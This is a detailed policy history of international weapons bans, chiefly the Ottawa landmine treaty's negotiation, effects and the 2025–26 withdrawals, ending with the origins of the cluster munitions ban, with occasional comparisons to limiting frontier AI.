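### Older bans that held or failed

Poison gas is the hardest case for the view that only useless weapons get banned. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Yet states have mostly refrained from using it in war. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering gas causes and to fear that the enemy would reply in kind. Germany killed with gas on a huge scale in the Second World War but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with it. Bashar al-Assad later used it against Syrians who had no means of retaliating with gas.

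Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but nuclear-armed states have kept them because they offer a decisive advantage. This comparison is probably the best evidence that military value limits what moral revulsion can achieve. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Gas was useful, but armies could fight without it. She also credits the 1993 chemical weapons convention's inspectors and its ban on possession, which strengthened a 1925 protocol that had prohibited only use.

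Submarines and bombers were more valuable than gas, and they were also regulated differently, since early in the twentieth century states tried to limit how armed forces used them rather than ban them. A submarine that had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it lost the concealment it depended on. States at first observed some of the limits in wartime, then abandoned them when they proved impractical. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans might have lasted longer because simple rules are easier to follow. This is hard to believe of aircraft, which armies wanted for many purposes.

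Expanding bullets clearly work, since police forces use them, yet many states have renounced them in war since the Hague declaration of 1899. That ban built on the St Petersburg Declaration, and Scharre and Lamberth regard such earlier rules as an advantage for a new ban that has little to do with the weapon's usefulness. But Trabucco notes that many colonial powers argued the ban applied only to wars between European nations.

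These comparisons rely on scholars' judgements of how useful and how horrible each weapon was, often made long after the outcome was known. They still count against the strict claim that only weapons of little military use get banned, because some useful weapons have come under lasting restraint, usually where armies had alternatives or feared retaliation, and where the rule was simple. The role of retaliation is a particular problem for humanitarian disarmament, whose bans do not depend on reciprocity. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies during war.

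### Whether campaigns change what armies want

The political scientist Richard Price, whose research Horowitz and Macdonald draw on, argued instead in 1998 that campaigns can change what armies regard as useful. If so, armies may have seen little use for a banned weapon partly because of the campaign, and their view cannot be treated as a separate cause of the ban.

Some of the evidence fits Price's view. Blagden found that armies had almost always accepted the value of anti-personnel mines without question, and he could find no systematic study by a professional military organisation of whether the mines had worked in combat. The ICRC reports that political pressure then led five countries, including Canada and Belgium, to review the mines' military value and renounce or suspend their use. If low utility had been enough to make armies give up the mines, these armies could have done so years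 earlier.

But other armies had avoided mines before any campaign against them. In 1988 South African engineers persuaded their commanders to drop plans for a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia. Laying it would have taken months and cost millions of rand, and an enemy could have driven around it in about half an hour. Zimbabwe's army fought in Mozambique in the 1980s without anti-personnel mines, although many of its soldiers had used them when they were guerrillas.

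Military experts unanimously supported mines at a meeting in 1994 and unanimously supported a ban at another in 1996. This is weak evidence that military experts changed their minds, because the first meeting consisted of national experts describing how their own forces used mines, while the officers at the second spoke only for themselves.

Records from the same army before and after the campaign would be better evidence. If its tests and combat losses had already led it to cut back on mines, the campaign probably had little effect on its judgement of them. If the army changed its assessment only after ministers came under pressure, while the threat and the available weapons stayed the same, that would support Price's explanation.

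Armies' later purchases would also help show whether they had stopped valuing what mines did. Canada's military still considered some form of anti-personnel obstacle essential after the ban, and commissioned Roy and Friesen to begin a three-part study of whether it needed a replacement. Armies outside the treaty offer another test, because those that stopped using mines only to avoid criticism would probably keep them in their stockpiles and war plans.

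The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 complicate both explanations. Tollefsen and Evans argue that drones, sensors and precision weapons have made anti-personnel mines even less useful than they were in 1997, yet five states left the treaty citing national security and military necessity. If they are right, demand for mines rose while their usefulness fell, despite decades of stigma. Their evidence from Ukraine is inconclusive, however. They found no significant sign of a measurable military advantage in Russian and Norwegian analyses of the war's first 1,000 days, but reports on the fighting rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines.

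## 1996–1999: how the landmine treaty was negotiated without the major powers

Supporters of a total ban on landmines met in Ottawa in October 1996, five months after negotiations under the CCW's consensus rule had produced a weak protocol. Governments returned to the city in December 1997 to sign a ban. The standalone talks between those two meetings, in which no state had a veto, became known as the Ottawa Process.

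### Canada sets a deadline

Some governments began planning an alternative to the CCW talks before those talks ended. Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* reports that eight governments, including Canada, Austria, Mexico and Norway, started discussing one with the ICRC and the landmine campaign in January 1996. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) says that Canada admitted to its October conference only states that endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent talks on a ban. Fifty governments took full part, including the United States, and another 24, including Russia and India, came as observers.

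On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby write that the invitation surprised the delegations. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the campaign supported the idea at once, but only about 50 governments had publicly backed a total ban. Many people thought the CCW protocol was the strictest agreement states would accept.

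A State Department official told Kirkey that a deadline such as 2000 for eliminating mines would be "wholly artificial" and inconsistent with US security commitments. In January 1997 the Clinton administration decided to pursue a ban only in the Conference on Disarmament. *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* (Leklem) reports its argument that Russia and China, two of the largest producers of mines, belonged to the Conference and criticized the Canadian effort. By August the Conference had still not opened negotiations, which seems to have suited Canada. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) cites sources close to the Canadian government who said Canada wanted the Conference to stay off the subject until the ban was written.

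### From a draft treaty to a list of voters

Austria's delegation brought a draft treaty to Ottawa and sent it to governments worldwide in November 1996. Austria kept control of the text and revised it twice after hearing other governments' comments. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010) lists the original core group as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland.

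In February 1997, 111 governments met in Vienna to discuss the draft. They disagreed most about the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Austria had copied the word "primarily" from the CCW protocol's definition, and the ICRC and the campaign wanted it removed because it left a loophole. Austria removed it in March. The new draft also made clear that anti-vehicle mines did not count as anti-personnel mines just because they had anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when someone tampers with it.

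In April, 121 countries met in Bonn to discuss verification. Germany wanted more than self-reporting. Mexico opposed verification, partly on legal principle and partly because it thought checks would be impractical, since mines are easy to make, smuggle and hide. The ICRC favoured independent investigation but urged governments not to delay the ban over it. The eventual compromise lets a majority of the states parties send a fact-finding mission to a member suspected of cheating. The member must admit the mission, which can arrive with 72 hours' notice and stay for up to 14 days.

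The last preparatory conference, in Brussels in June, decided who would negotiate the final text. Of the 156 states present, 97 signed a declaration that the treaty must contain a comprehensive ban, a duty to destroy stockpiles, and help with mine clearance. In what Casey-Maslen calls a "selection process", only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo. The others could attend as observers.

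### How the voting rule worked without a vote

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, a day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines. Ninety states took part as full participants and 32 as observers. Jacob Selebi, a South African diplomat, chaired the talks under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote when delegates could not reach consensus.

The conference never voted. Selebi and the diplomats helping him judged what the majority wanted and moved on, because everyone knew how a vote would probably go. Changing the Austrian draft required a two-thirds majority, so if all 90 participants voted, 31 opponents could block a change. African states made up about a third of the participants and wanted an immediate ban without exceptions, so they needed few allies to block exceptions. The rule also favoured whoever had written the draft, because its wording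 stood by default.

Campaigners had more influence than their observer status suggests. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included a representative of a non-governmental organisation in their delegations, and some of these representatives negotiated for their governments over aid for mine clearance and victims. Human Rights Watch quotes an American negotiator who complained that campaigners had "virtually equal status" in the delegations and called the talks "a free for all".

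### What the United States asked for

On 18 August, two weeks before the conference, the United States announced that it would take part after all. The entry condition could not keep out a government that accepted the goal on paper and then sought exceptions. The Americans arrived with several demands and, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, insisted that the other states accept all of them.

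The United States wanted an exception for Korea. Its proposed wording exempted activities in support of a United Nations command where that command had concluded an armistice. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), President Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that the mines there were not part of the humanitarian problem because they lay in marked fields with no villages nearby.

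The United States also wanted to keep its mixed systems, which combine anti-tank mines with anti-personnel mines that protect them from enemy soldiers. The draft allowed anti-handling devices attached to an anti-tank mine or placed under it. The Americans proposed adding "or near", which would have made the separate anti-personnel mines permitted devices. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* says this change would have exempted three American weapons from the ban. Other delegates asked what distance counted as "near", and one negotiator compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Clinton thought it unfair that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but banned American ones, especially as the American mines destroyed themselves after a short time.

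The third demand was for more time, and Leklem reports two versions of it. In one, the treaty would not enter into force until a majority of the countries that produced and used mines had ratified it. In the other, a state could defer some of its obligations for nine years.

The United States also wanted a right to withdraw if attacked and, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, permission for states to join with reservations. Its request for stronger verification was less controversial, and Australia was inclined to support it.

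The delegation later dropped the Korean exception and relied on the nine-year deferral, which would have let the United States keep mines in Korea for that period. Velin reports that Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, phoned Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The campaign and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. On 16 September the United States obtained a 24-hour suspension of the talks to look for support. The next day its chief delegate, Eric Newsom, announced that he had not found enough (RFE/RL 1997), and the conference agreed to adopt the text without the American changes. It formally adopted the treaty on 18 September.

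### Why the other governments refused

An exception for one country would have been hard to deny to others. Venezuela, for example, wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and most governments that lay mines could claim such a threat. The American withdrawal clause had a similar defect because it would have released a state from the ban just when it was most likely to want mines.

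Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much. Velin heard in the corridors that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so even a treaty weak enough for the United States to sign would not include them. Axworthy said the governments at Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

The American case had some merit, and Australia, Germany, Spain and Japan were open to parts of it. The two sides were fairly close on timing. The treaty required its first members to destroy their stocks by 2003. After refusing to sign, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that the United States could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. The conference considered a general transition period, but Maslen and Herby write that governments dropped it because the Americans did not think the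 proposed version would let them join early.

Mixed systems were probably the harder problem, because a deferral would have expired, while the words "or near" would have stayed in the treaty for any member to use. Clinton said he could "never agree" to give up the anti-tank weapons, so more time alone might not have persuaded him to sign.

The refusal had a drawback that the treaty's supporters tended to play down. American officials pointed out that the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had not committed to signing accounted for half or more of the world's "historical activity" with mines. Russia complained that the text did not reflect the interests of states outside the talks. A senior official told Velin that the treaty's details on definition and verification "cut the line" to Russia, China and India. But those governments had been free to support the Brussels Declaration,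 and there is little sign that softer wording would have persuaded them to join.

### The treaty they adopted

The final text has 22 articles. Comparing it with Austria's first draft shows where the core group gave way:

| Provision | First Austrian draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an anti-personnel mine | "Primarily" designed to be set off by a person | Designed to be set off by a person |
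| Time to destroy stockpiles | One year, with a possible one-year deferral | Four years |
| Time to clear mined land | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten years |
| Reservations | None | None |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 40 |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events threaten supreme interests | Six months' notice, but no exit during an armed conflict |

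Negotiators tightened the definition of a banned mine but allowed countries to extend their deadlines for clearing mines. This made sense for a coalition that included badly mined countries. They could accept a complete ban on new mines at once, but some would need decades to clear the old ones. A short deadline would have put those countries in breach because they were too poor to meet it. Allowing extensions made it easier for them to join without weakening the ban on use.

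The ban on reservations reinforced the clear definition, because refusing exceptions at Oslo would have been pointless if states could write their own on joining. The text also bans developing anti-personnel mines, which Maslen and Herby describe as a first for a humanitarian law treaty. It allows members to keep only the minimum number of mines they need for training in detection and clearance.

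Some governments wanted the treaty to require more than 40 ratifications to take effect, because giving up mines affected their security. The ICRC replied that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two. The figure of 40 did not depend on which countries ratified, unlike the first version of the American delay.

The withdrawal clause was a compromise between governments that wanted to forbid withdrawal and those that wanted to make it simple. It stops a country already at war from leaving to lay mines, but lets one that only fears war leave after six months.

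### Signature and entry into force

When the Oslo conference closed, estimates of how many states would sign the treaty ranged from 70 to more than 100. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed in Ottawa by Casey-Maslen's count, or 121 by Maslen and Herby's. At least 30 of them had not been full participants at Oslo, so the treaty drew signatories from beyond the small group of like-minded states that negotiated it. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately.

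The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. Its terms required a wait of about six months after the fortieth ratification, which must therefore have come in September 1998, less than two years after Axworthy's speech. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and they opposed later treaties of this kind in a similar way.

### A bargaining example

An example with invented numbers shows what a coalition gains and loses by going ahead alone. Five states are negotiating what percentage of its stocks of a weapon each must destroy. Each state has a preferred cut and a maximum it would accept, and prefers a weak agreement to none.

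| State | Preferred cut | Largest acceptable cut | Weapons held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| B | 90% | 100% | 100 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 100 |
| D | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| E | 10% | 20% | 1,500 |

Under consensus, E can block any cut above 20 percent. The most the others can get is a 20 percent cut by all five states, which would destroy 400 of the 2,000 weapons.

Now suppose A, B and C hold their own talks, open only to states that accept a cut of at least 75 percent as the goal. They decide by a two-thirds vote. B's preference of 90 percent wins, because A and B prefer it to 80 percent, and B and C prefer it to 100 percent. All three can accept the result. The limit is more than four times as strict, but it covers only 300 weapons, of which the states destroy 270.

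The weaker treaty does better by this measure because E holds most of the weapons. The strict treaty would destroy more only if its members held over 22 percent of the total (20/90, the weak limit divided by the strict one), and here they hold 15 percent. The strict treaty would match the weaker one if the stigma it created led D and E to give up about 8 percent of their weapons without joining. A coalition to limit frontier AI that lacked the leading countries would depend heavily on similar influence over nonmembers.

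The example also helps explain the dispute at Oslo. Requiring everyone to cut only 50 percent would bring in D but destroy only 250 weapons, fewer than the strict treaty would without D. Letting only D make the smaller cut would destroy 370, which supports an American exception. But if A, B and C then claimed the same exception, the total would fall to 250. The core group's refusal was reasonable if it expected other countries to seek exceptions too, and Venezuela's request suggests that they might have.

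A count of weapons gives a mine in a guarded Korean field the same weight as one on an Angolan farm, though the one on the farm is more likely to hurt civilians. Clinton used that difference to argue for an exception for Korea. The difference also supports going ahead without the United States, because the signatories included Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, where mines were doing some of the worst harm to civilians.

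## 1999–2026: what the landmine ban achieved and why five members left

In November 2026 the Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members, and the United States, Russia and China had still not joined. Most public knowledge of how members have behaved comes from *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign has an interest in the treaty looking worthwhile, although it publishes violations by members.

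### Stockpiles, factories and minefields

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of its members' stockpiles. Human Rights Watch, which contributes to the Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Of the 162 members, 157 declare that they have no stockpile. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively.

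Production has also shrunk. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), more than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the ban (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The 2025 edition listed 12 producers, and the 2026 edition lists 15. The list is broad because it includes any state that has not ruled out future production. Singapore is on it, although its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business. According to the 2026 edition, only India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea are actively making or developing mines.

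Clearing mined land has been much slower. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five had done so by late that year. Of the 32 countries that still had clearance deadlines, 26 had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. Members declared 1,115 square kilometres safe in 2024 and destroyed at least 105,640 mines, but 80 percent of that land was declared safe through non-technical surveys, in which teams use records and interviews to rule out areas wrongly suspected of being mined. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that members declared less land safe in 2025 and that a freeze on American foreign aid disrupted clearance programmes worldwide.

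### What the casualty figures measure

The Monitor's researchers compile casualty figures from public information, including government reports, news stories and a database of conflict incidents, and send questionnaires to clearance organisations. They do not report from war zones. Their total covers everyone recorded as killed or injured by mines of any kind or by explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and cluster bomblets, so it includes many casualties from weapons the treaty does not ban. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, about a quarter. Improvised mines, which the treaty also bans if a person can set them off, caused another 2,077.

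The table shows selected years. The figures for 1999, 2013, 2016 and 2023 come from earlier editions of the Monitor, and those for 2020 to 2022 from The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, a Russian news report on the latest edition.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | over 9,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,300 |
| 2016 | over 8,500 |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | about 5,500 |
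| 2022 | about 4,700 |
| 2023 | about 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by almost two thirds in the treaty's first 14 years, and supporters often credited the ban. Casualties then rose again while membership was still growing. The Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, an average of 6,374 a year, and the 2025 total was above that average. Annual casualties seem to track wars more closely than treaty membership. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025.

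The totals also depend on how quickly records arrive. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) gave 745 casualties for Myanmar in 2025. By November, late reports from that badly documented war had raised the figure to 1,891, adding more than 1,100 people to the world total, while the figures for Syria, Afghanistan and Ukraine had not changed. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr*, the campaign's experts acknowledge that many deaths and injuries are never recorded and that the true number is probably higher.

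Syria's count rose by 587 in 2025, which is 90 percent of the worldwide increase in casualties. Several news reports also attributed the increase to Myanmar, but its count was 138 lower than the figure the Monitor had published for 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the Monitor, who attributes Syria's figure to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The increase therefore came mostly from weapons left over from an earlier war. It is almost no evidence about the countries that left the treaty, which had yet to lay new mines.

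### The effect on states outside the treaty

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change how all states are expected to behave even if the most powerful ones refuse to join. The collapse of the legal trade in mines is probably the best evidence for this. Nine non-members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have at some point declared a formal moratorium on exports. From 1999 until late 2024, the Monitor did not conclusively document any transfer of anti-personnel mines between states.

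Iran may have been an exception. It claims to have stopped exporting mines in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In August 2025 its defence ministry was still advertising two types for export.

Export moratoria began before the treaty, so the treaty does not fully explain the end of the trade in mines. The United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, when the campaign was just starting and five years before the treaty existed. The treaty may have helped to keep moratoria in place.

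A correction to China's figure could explain nearly all of the estimated decline in non-members' stockpiles, so the decline is not strong evidence that the treaty led them to destroy mines. The Monitor estimated these stockpiles at 160 million mines in 1999 and now thinks they may be below 50 million. It had once put China's stockpile at 110 million, but in 2014 China told it that the number was under five million. The campaign is unsure how China counted.

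American landmine policy has changed with almost every president. In 2004 George W. Bush abandoned Bill Clinton's goal of joining the treaty. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration stopped producing mines and restricted their use to Korea. Donald Trump reversed this in 2020. Joe Biden restored the restrictions in June 2022 and promised not to export mines, then announced on 20 November 2024 that he would send some to Ukraine. A second shipment followed in December. A Ukrainian unit later posted pictures of the American artillery shells, each of which scatters 36 mines.

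At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about the transfers, but their objections had no evident effect on American policy. The Monitor's 2026 edition lists the United States as a possible user of anti-personnel mines, according to The National. The ban has given American officials a reason to avoid mines, and for long periods they did, but it has not stopped any administration that thought mines were worth the criticism.

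Russia's conduct in Ukraine shows that stigma may do little to restrain a major power at war. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine there since February 2022. The newest, the POM-3, has a seismic sensor that detects footsteps, and its designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians. Human Rights Watch verified footage of Russian drones dropping small plastic mines on residential areas of Kherson. After abstaining for years on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, Russia was the only state to vote against the resolution in 2024.

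That resolution passed with 173 votes when the treaty had 164 members, so at least nine non-members supported it. A government gives up very little by voting for it. Singapore voted in favor while explaining that a blanket ban might be counterproductive, and all five countries that have since left the treaty also voted for it. Whether states buy, store and lay mines is much better evidence of a norm than how they vote.

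Armed groups cannot join the treaty, but at least 70 have promised since 1997 to stop using anti-personnel mines. Most did so through a pledge organised by Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. These promises can lapse when the group dissolves or the peace process behind them fails. Eight groups in Myanmar agreed in a 2015 ceasefire to stop laying mines, but the commitment appears to have lapsed after the 2021 coup. The Monitor found no new pledges between January 2024 and October 2025, when armed groups laid mines in at least ten countries that belong to the treaty. In Colombia alone, the government recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024 and attributed 708 of them to dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016.

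### Whether the treaty caused its members' restraint

Treaty members lay mines far less often than non-members, but a selection effect could explain this even if the treaty had no influence on them. A government that does not fear invasion gives up little by joining, while one that expects a war has a reason to stay out, so the members could be the countries that needed mines least.

Comparing mine use by treaty members and non-members can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 countries face no serious threat and never lay mines, while another 20 do face one and half of them lay mines. All 80 safe countries join the treaty, along with four of the threatened ones, two of which lay mines. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, only two of the 84 members lay mines, or about 2 percent, compared with eight of the 16 non-members, or 50 percent. Comparing only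 the threatened countries would show that the treaty had no effect, because half of them lay mines in both groups.

The treaty's actual membership partly fits this pattern. Hostile neighbours have often both stayed out, as with North and South Korea, India and Pakistan, Israel and Syria, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. By contrast, the two countries that joined in 2025, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, are small Pacific states with no land borders.

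Selection does not explain everything. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique joined after wars in which both sides had used mines heavily, though the end of the fighting also removed much of their reason to lay more. Finland joined in 2012 despite its long border with Russia. Comparing members with non-members would also understate the treaty's effect if the stigma restrained some non-members.

Figures on stockpile destruction are less vulnerable to the selection problem than figures on use. A country at peace might never lay its mines, but it could easily keep them in a depot for decades. The treaty gave members four years to destroy them. Destroying the mines also makes it harder for a country to change course. Finland destroyed its stockpile as a member and does not expect to start making new mines until 2028, about two years after it left.

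The few members that have ended up in a conflict are the most informative cases. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border. Both countries belong to the treaty, and Cambodia had hosted its review conference eight months earlier. A Thai soldier lost his leg to a mine on 23 July, and four days of fighting followed. Cambodia said the mines were old and on its own territory. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

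Thailand used the treaty's procedure for requesting clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia replied in October, but the exchange did not settle who was right. Over a year later, The National still described the mine use as reported but unconfirmed.

### Five members leave

No country left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from it. Lithuania had just left the cluster munitions treaty. On 1 April, Finland's prime minister announced that his country would also prepare to leave the landmine treaty.

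| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to acquire new stocks |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to produce them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
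| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026 |

The four defence ministers argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted to give their armed forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern border. Finland's prime minister made a similar argument about preparing for the future, but said the country did not face an immediate military threat.

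The armed forces of some departing states had recently seen no need to leave. Latvia's advised against withdrawal in January 2024. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were only a small addition to other barriers, did little against mechanised infantry, and needed soldiers to watch them around the clock. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military objectives without withdrawing. Finland's defence forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines "a critical and necessary capability".

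The governments were entitled to reach a different conclusion. Merilo had said only that there was currently no need to withdraw, and because leaving the treaty takes six months, a government has to judge the danger well in advance. They could also point to Ukraine, whose president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, welcomed the American mines as essential for stopping Russian assaults. Ukrainian units have reported dropping mines from drones to stop Russian soldiers infiltrating their positions, a use that Kalniņš's remarks about mechanised forces did not address. An army at war wanting mines is relevant evidence, though it does not prove that they work.

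Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, thinks the governments want to show their citizens that they are doing something about the threat. She asks how mines could protect anyone from drone attacks, and would rather the governments spent the money on advanced equipment. Her question is fair, but an army can worry about infantry as well as drones.

Poland's plans are the largest by far. News reports in March 2025 mentioned a million mines for its borders with Belarus and Russia. If Poland buys almost 15 million, it will have a bigger stockpile than any country except Russia, which has an estimated 26.5 million. That purchase and Finland's million would together equal more than a quarter of the mines that treaty members have destroyed. Polish officials have also said Poland might export mines to allies, which would further weaken the ban on trade.

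The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC, a group of African states and at least 22 members of the treaty objected to the withdrawals. More than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern. None of the five reconsidered. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines described the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted". The five had been members in good standing and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. In October 2024 Finland and four other Nordic countries urged every state to join the treaty without delay, but six months later Finland announced that it was leaving.

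Before the withdrawals, the treaty included all 27 members of the European Union and 31 of the 32 members of NATO. It now includes 22 EU members and 26 NATO members.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war with Russia. On 18 July 2025 it instead notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war.

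An explanatory note to the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Ukraine argues that it joined the landmine treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion removed the basis for its consent.

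The campaign and Human Rights Watch reject this argument. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", forbids reservations and prevents members from leaving during a war, so its drafters clearly expected it to apply in wartime, including during an invasion. It is hard to see how Ukraine could meet the requirement that nobody foresaw the change, even if it did not expect a war on this scale.

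They also argue that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from relying on Article 62 in wartime. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because Article 73 says only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves them to other rules of international law. Ukraine cannot rely on a Russian breach either, because Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

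Ukraine had probably violated the landmine ban well before it claimed to suspend the treaty. Human Rights Watch found that Ukrainian rockets had scattered anti-personnel mines around the city of Izium in 2022, while Russian forces held it, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. A UN commission of inquiry also concluded that Ukrainian forces had likely used such mines there. Ukraine promised to investigate, and in April 2025 it was still reporting that it did not produce anti-personnel mines.

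By then, volunteers were raising money online to 3D-print 10,000 mines for drones to drop. They said the mines would have no self-destruct mechanism. Another advertisement offered simple mines at 100 hryvnia (about $2.50) each for orders of 1,000. The 2025 edition of the Monitor reported "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use. Human Rights Watch now states that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used the mines in violation of the treaty.

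The restriction on leaving in wartime has therefore had two effects that its drafters probably did not want. It has kept Ukraine legally bound without stopping it from using mines. It also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to withdraw in peacetime, because the country cannot leave once a war begins.

### Living next to a holdout

At the start of 2025, eight members of the treaty shared a land border with Russia. Five have since left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations. The other two, Norway and Russia's close ally Belarus, remain members without qualification.

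Living next to a holdout is not enough to make a country leave. The Baltic states and Finland accepted the ban for years while Russia kept the world's largest stockpile of mines. In 2025 Russia was still outside the treaty, but by then it had invaded Ukraine and was using mines there on a huge scale. Lebanon, whose land neighbours Israel and Syria are both holdouts, joined the treaty during a conflict, after the five had announced their departure. Gabelnick presents this as proof that countries in danger can still choose the ban. It is only one case, but it shows that the reaction of Russia's neighbours was not inevitable.

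The withdrawals suggest that some members accepted a ban without reciprocity only as long as they did not expect to fight a country that had not joined it. They may have been sincerely committed, but they had not yet faced that prospect.

Anti-personnel mines mainly matter to countries that expect soldiers to cross their territory, so Russia's stockpile gave most members of the landmine treaty little reason to reconsider their membership. A treaty limiting frontier AI could be more fragile. If a country outside it gained a military or economic advantage from advanced AI, even distant members might feel threatened, and many more could face the kind of pressure to leave that Finland and Poland felt.

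## 2003–2026: the ban on cluster munitions

The landmine ban covers only weapons designed to explode when a person sets them off. It therefore excludes unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions, even though these injure people in the same way. A second campaign set out to ban cluster munitions, a harder task because armies generally valued them more than mines.

### How the weapon fails

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters explosive submunitions, or bomblets. One shell can hit soldiers and vehicles spread over a wide area. Corsi, in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, traces the weapon's use to 1943. American aircraft dropped an estimated 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and perhaps 80 million failed to explode.

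Even a low failure rate leaves many live bomblets, because each weapon carries so many. The American M26 rocket, which Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006, held 644 bomblets, and a launcher carried 12 rockets, so a full salvo released 7,728 bomblets. At the 16 percent failure rate found in American tests, more than 1,200 would remain live on the ground. At the 1 percent limit that the Pentagon set in 2001 for future weapons, about 77 would.

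Failure rates also vary with the ground, the vegetation and the angle of impact, so a rate measured on a firm test range may be a poor guide to how the same bomblets will perform in a ploughed field or an orchard.

### From The Hague to Dublin

Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague in November 2003, months after American and British forces used the weapon in Iraq. At first the coalition asked only that governments stop using, making and trading cluster munitions until they had solved the humanitarian problems the weapons caused. Belgium passed the first national ban in 2006.

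The 2006 war in Lebanon made the problem much harder to ignore. UN officials estimated that Israel had fired some four million bomblets, about 90 percent of them in the last three days of the fighting, when a ceasefire was already in sight. As many as a million failed to explode, and people returning to their villages found them in gardens and olive groves.

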